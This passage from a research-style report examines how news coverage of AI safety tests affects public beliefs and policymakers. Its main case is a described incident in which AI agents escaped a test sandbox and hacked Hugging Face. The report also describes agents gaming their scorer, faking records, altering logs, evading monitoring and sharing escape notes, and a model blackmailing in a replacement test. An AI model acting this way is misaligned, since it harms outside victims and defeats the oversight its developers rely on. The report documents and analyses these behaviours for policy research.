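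### Questions with a correct answer

Researchers need to know what people ought to believe about a risk before they can show that coverage distorts those beliefs. Experts are a poor standard when they disagree. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years and 19% expected more, so many experts would agree with a member of the public who gave either answer. Experts' estimates of extinction risk are even harder to check.

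Facts about a particular test are different, because anyone can look them up. Researchers could show people a news story and then quiz them. The quiz should include some mistakes that make AI look more dangerous and some that make it look safer, so that researchers can tell distortion from plain confusion. The table gives examples from the blackmail and GAO tests described earlier.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer to count | Effect of the mistake |
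|---|---|---|---|
| Who did Claude Opus 4 threaten? | A fictional engineer | A real engineer | More alarming |
| What could it do besides blackmail? | Only accept replacement | Choose from several honest options | More alarming |
| How often did GAO test each chatbot? | Once | Many times | More alarming |
| Did GAO's investigators get past the safeguards? | Yes, on all four platforms | No | More reassuring |
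| Did blackmail stop when researchers told Opus 4 not to exploit personal affairs? | No, it continued in 37% of runs | Yes | More reassuring |
| Did models from other companies also attempt blackmail? | Yes | No | More reassuring |

Researchers would randomly assign people to see the original headline, the same headline with the word "test" added, the full story, or an unrelated story. Suppose people who see the unrelated story make 30% of the possible alarming mistakes and 30% of the possible reassuring ones, while those who see the original headline make 50% and 20%. The headline would have shifted beliefs towards alarm by 30 percentage points, combining a 20-point rise in alarming mistakes with a 10-point fall in reassuring ones. If both kinds of mistake had risen equally, the headline would have confused people without making AI seem more dangerous.

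The study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share who make a particular mistake. If it repeated the quiz two weeks later and a quarter of participants dropped out, it would need to start with about 520 in each group. Results that few people have heard of would work best, because many participants might already know about the blackmail test. The researchers should also ask about worry separately, because adding "test" to the headline might correct the mistake about the engineer but leave people just as worried, possibly with good reason.

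Researchers could measure the distortion that comes from leaving results out, which a quiz about individual stories would miss. They could collect 100 published safety results, 10 of them alarming, and ask working editors to pick 10 for a news page. One group of participants would read the editors' page and another 10 results chosen at random. Both groups would then estimate how many of the 100 were alarming. Each group's average error would directly measure the distortion, and the difference between the groups would show how much of it came from the editors' choices.

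## Evidence on lawmakers and regulators

Coverage of AI tests can influence policy in three ways: officials may act on what they read in the news, respond to voters whom the news has worried, or use statistics that researchers compiled from news stories. No published study appears to have measured how much AI coverage changes what legislatures do, or what lawmakers know about particular tests. But officials who write to an AI company often cite their sources, so outsiders can check where a claim came from and whether it changed as it was repeated.

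### Worried voters

Voters' worries seem to have had little effect on US federal policy so far. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but President Trump sees no need for new regulation and has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News. One explanation is that few voters count AI among their top issues, so a politician who ignores it probably loses little support.

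After an AI test went badly wrong in July 2026, prominent Republicans demanded answers, as did Democrats. If lawmakers were only following their own voters, we would expect the demands to come mostly from Democrats, whose voters are more worried about AI.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic said Claude models had hacked into three companies during its cybersecurity tests.

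OpenAI then let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety group, investigate at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had accidentally given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the software that scored their work. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

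The investigators took no payment, but they mostly studied a single week, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they had marked. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's feedback.

### What officials cited

The first demand from Congress came on 31 July, in a letter from the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states wrote three days later (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 10 August, 29 House members sent a letter (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Casar, a Democrat, found OpenAI's reply inadequate and wrote again in September. Senator Blumenthal, also a Democrat, sent a letter a week later (Office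 of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

| Letter | Main demand | News outlets cited | Other sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee, 31 July | A briefing | Reuters, Wired, Business Insider | OpenAI |
| 15 state attorneys general, 3 August | Keep all records and halt similar tests | Reuters, BBC, Tom's Hardware | OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| Casar and 28 others, 10 August | Release the logs and answer 23 questions | Politico, Axios, Reuters | OpenAI, Hugging Face, a podcast |
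| Casar, 2 September | Answer the remaining questions | None | OpenAI, METR and Redwood, technical reports |
| Blumenthal, 9 September | Answer seven questions | New York Times, Time | METR and Redwood, a wiki, Hacker News, posts on X |

The three early letters all drew on both news stories and the companies' own accounts. By September, Casar could work from longer technical reports and cited no journalism, while Blumenthal still cited two news outlets and several informal websites. Citations are an imperfect guide to how lawmakers' offices learn of something, because a staff member may read about it in a newspaper and then cite the company post behind the story.

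Reporters also gave officials information that the companies had not published. Reuters, relying partly on unnamed sources, reported that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that one agent had left notes on how others could escape OpenAI's controls. Casar and the other House members asked about both claims, which they would not have known about from the original reports alone. In the follow-up, Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not described, confirmed or denied the disconnected monitoring in any document.

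### Which details survived

The attorneys general included one important condition of the test, quoting OpenAI's statement that it had run the agents without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. They added a commentator's description of this as "a lot of words for 'no guardrails,' essentially". The lack of filters makes the result less typical of the products customers use, but it also makes OpenAI look more careless, which suited the letter's argument.

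They also stated as fact that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to "steal an answer key". The investigators' account, published three weeks later, contradicts this. According to the letter from the 29 House members, OpenAI's own early disclosures had described the agents as searching for the test answers, so the press did not invent the claim. In November, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) still repeated Hugging Face's statement that the agents wanted answers, without mentioning the investigators' account.

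The mistake probably did not affect the attorneys general's request. They asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests of advanced hacking until it could run them safely, and the escape alone would justify that. The reason for the agents' behavior matters more to anyone writing rules to prevent a repeat, because restricting access to the answers would do little good if agents are mainly trying to find out how the scoring works.

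The House members' August letter described a test by the UK AI Security Institute more carefully. In that test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. The members took the result from an OpenAI post published six days earlier. They included that it was a cybersecurity test and that the task had not required either action. They did not mention how many times the institute ran the test, so a reader cannot tell whether two is a lot.

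Lawmakers can also be inaccurate when they work from an original report. In September Casar wrote that agents had faked records and tried to alter logs "to avoid detection", which most readers would take to mean detection by people. Wijk and colleagues had found that, in the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not humans. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful fakes, all of them small. Casar described the investigation's limits more thoroughly, including the six days of access and the narrow range of dates. Those limits supported the demand for OpenAI to release more.

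Blumenthal's letter is the least clearly tied to a test. Citing a post on X, the senator wrote that OpenAI had disclosed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. The letter's opening paragraph restates this as "more prone to deception". The letter does not identify the test or give a rate, so OpenAI would have had to guess which result Blumenthal meant.

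These officials mostly kept the conditions that strengthened their complaints, whereas a headline writer might drop a condition simply because it is dull. But people who write to a company after an accident already have a grievance, so their letters may be a poor guide to how lawmakers use test results in general. The GAO's covert test of chatbots, for example, began with a senator's request rather than an accident.

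### The coverage or the event?

Several officials said they were responding to the news. In a press release, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats said that the subcommittee's request followed "reports" of the escape, and Blumenthal's office put "New Reporting" in the headline of *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). They might have been just as concerned had they learned of the break-in some other way, but officials with no private source have to rely on public accounts. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the state's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

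Other officials did have private sources. A European Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of the incidents before they became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claimed to have been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, summarising a Politico story). Bonta had signed an agreement with OpenAI the previous year that included security commitments, so his office already had a reason to be in contact with the company.

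Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September in response to OpenAI's own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His letter also cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. CyberScoop quotes Hawley as planning to investigate the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". Media attention to those warnings may therefore have widened an inquiry that began with a real event.

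Hawley and Blumenthal had already introduced a bill the year before that would make developers submit information about advanced models to the Department of Energy before release, and Blumenthal used the break-in as an argument for it. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) also published an open letter urging Congress to investigate on 29 July, two days before the subcommittee wrote to OpenAI.

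The incident itself could explain all of these responses, without any news distortion. Hundreds of AI agents broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test, and their developer failed to notice for days. That company was a real victim, whereas the blackmail test had only a fictional one. Regulators would have good reason to ask questions even if every newspaper had covered the story soberly.

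The legal action so far also depends on more than press reports. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November, alleging that the company had ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

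The European Commission announced on 1 September that it had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). It sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. It is unclear whether the law applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during testing.

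California's complaint alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Comparing how officials treated public and undisclosed incidents of similar seriousness could help researchers separate the effect of coverage from that of the event. If officials pursued only the public ones, that would suggest publicity matters. The complaint centres on the Hugging Face attack, but that may be because the attack did unusual harm to an outside company.

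### Incident databases built from news

News coverage can also reach policymakers by a third, less visible route, through incident databases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both draw on news reports to record failures and harms, and policymakers can use these records to judge which risks are common. An incident that reporters ignore is therefore likely to be missing from them. If California's figures are right, reporters who relied on OpenAI's disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of the company's incidents.

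The number of news outlets matters too. Suppose each outlet has a 2% chance of reporting any given incident, and a database includes the incident if at least one outlet does. With *n* outlets making independent decisions, the chance of inclusion is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

The chance that an incident enters the database is 87% in a country with 100 outlets and 18% in a country with 10. If each country had 1,000 incidents, the database would show about 870 for the first and 180 for the second. Outlets often follow each other's stories, so the real percentages would be lower, but a country with few outlets could still look much safer than it is. Similarly, the growth in AI coverage after ChatGPT's launch could have made incidents seem to increase even if their true number had stayed the same.

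Allaham and colleagues warn that coverage of AI risks varies by country and by an outlet's politics, and that risk assessors, policymakers and auditors should allow for this when they use news as evidence. News selection also shaped their own method, because they took 31 of their 40 search terms from New York Times articles and the other nine from stories in the AI Incident Database. For those nine, they examined 2,724 articles about 529 incidents, or about five per incident. Counting articles instead of incidents would give extra weight to the incidents that got the most coverage.

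News coverage is still useful because journalists are independent of AI companies and can expose harms that a company would prefer not to report. Allaham and colleagues cite the Dutch child benefit scandal and COMPAS, a program that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. A database built only from companies' reports would have a different and quite possibly worse bias.

Combining two sources would give a better estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a news-based list contains 40 incidents, a list of compulsory company reports contains 60, and 20 incidents are on both. The news list has caught a third of the reported incidents (20 of 60). If it caught a third of all incidents, the true total would be

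40 × 60 / 20 = 120

The two lists together contain 80 different incidents, so about 40 would be missing from both. Serious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which would make this estimate too low. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would help with the second list by having the Department of Energy collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control.

### Private briefings and official testers

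Officials can also get information without going through the press, as the Commission did when OpenAI and Anthropic gave it advance notice. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, already evaluates some companies' models, ABC News reports. Officials who can ask these testers how often a model failed, and under what conditions, rely much less on news coverage.

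The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information from developers and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including source code, and developers that refuse face fines. The office could use these powers to correct for both gaps in what companies publish and selective news coverage.

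How much regulators can learn from their own experts depends on staffing and access to models. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model prompted a parliamentary question, the European Commission said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The question is a sign that publicity can direct politicians' attention even where regulators have their own experts. The Next Web reported that the EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. The Commission could not fine companies for refusing access until 2 August.

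Some officials also receive private information that others don't. The Commission knew about the break-ins before the public did, and California's investigators obtained a count of incidents that OpenAI had not published. Casar, whose office had no power to compel an answer, received a reply that mostly pointed to documents already available. A backbench lawmaker therefore depends more than a regulator on what the press chooses to report, though both may help decide new rules.
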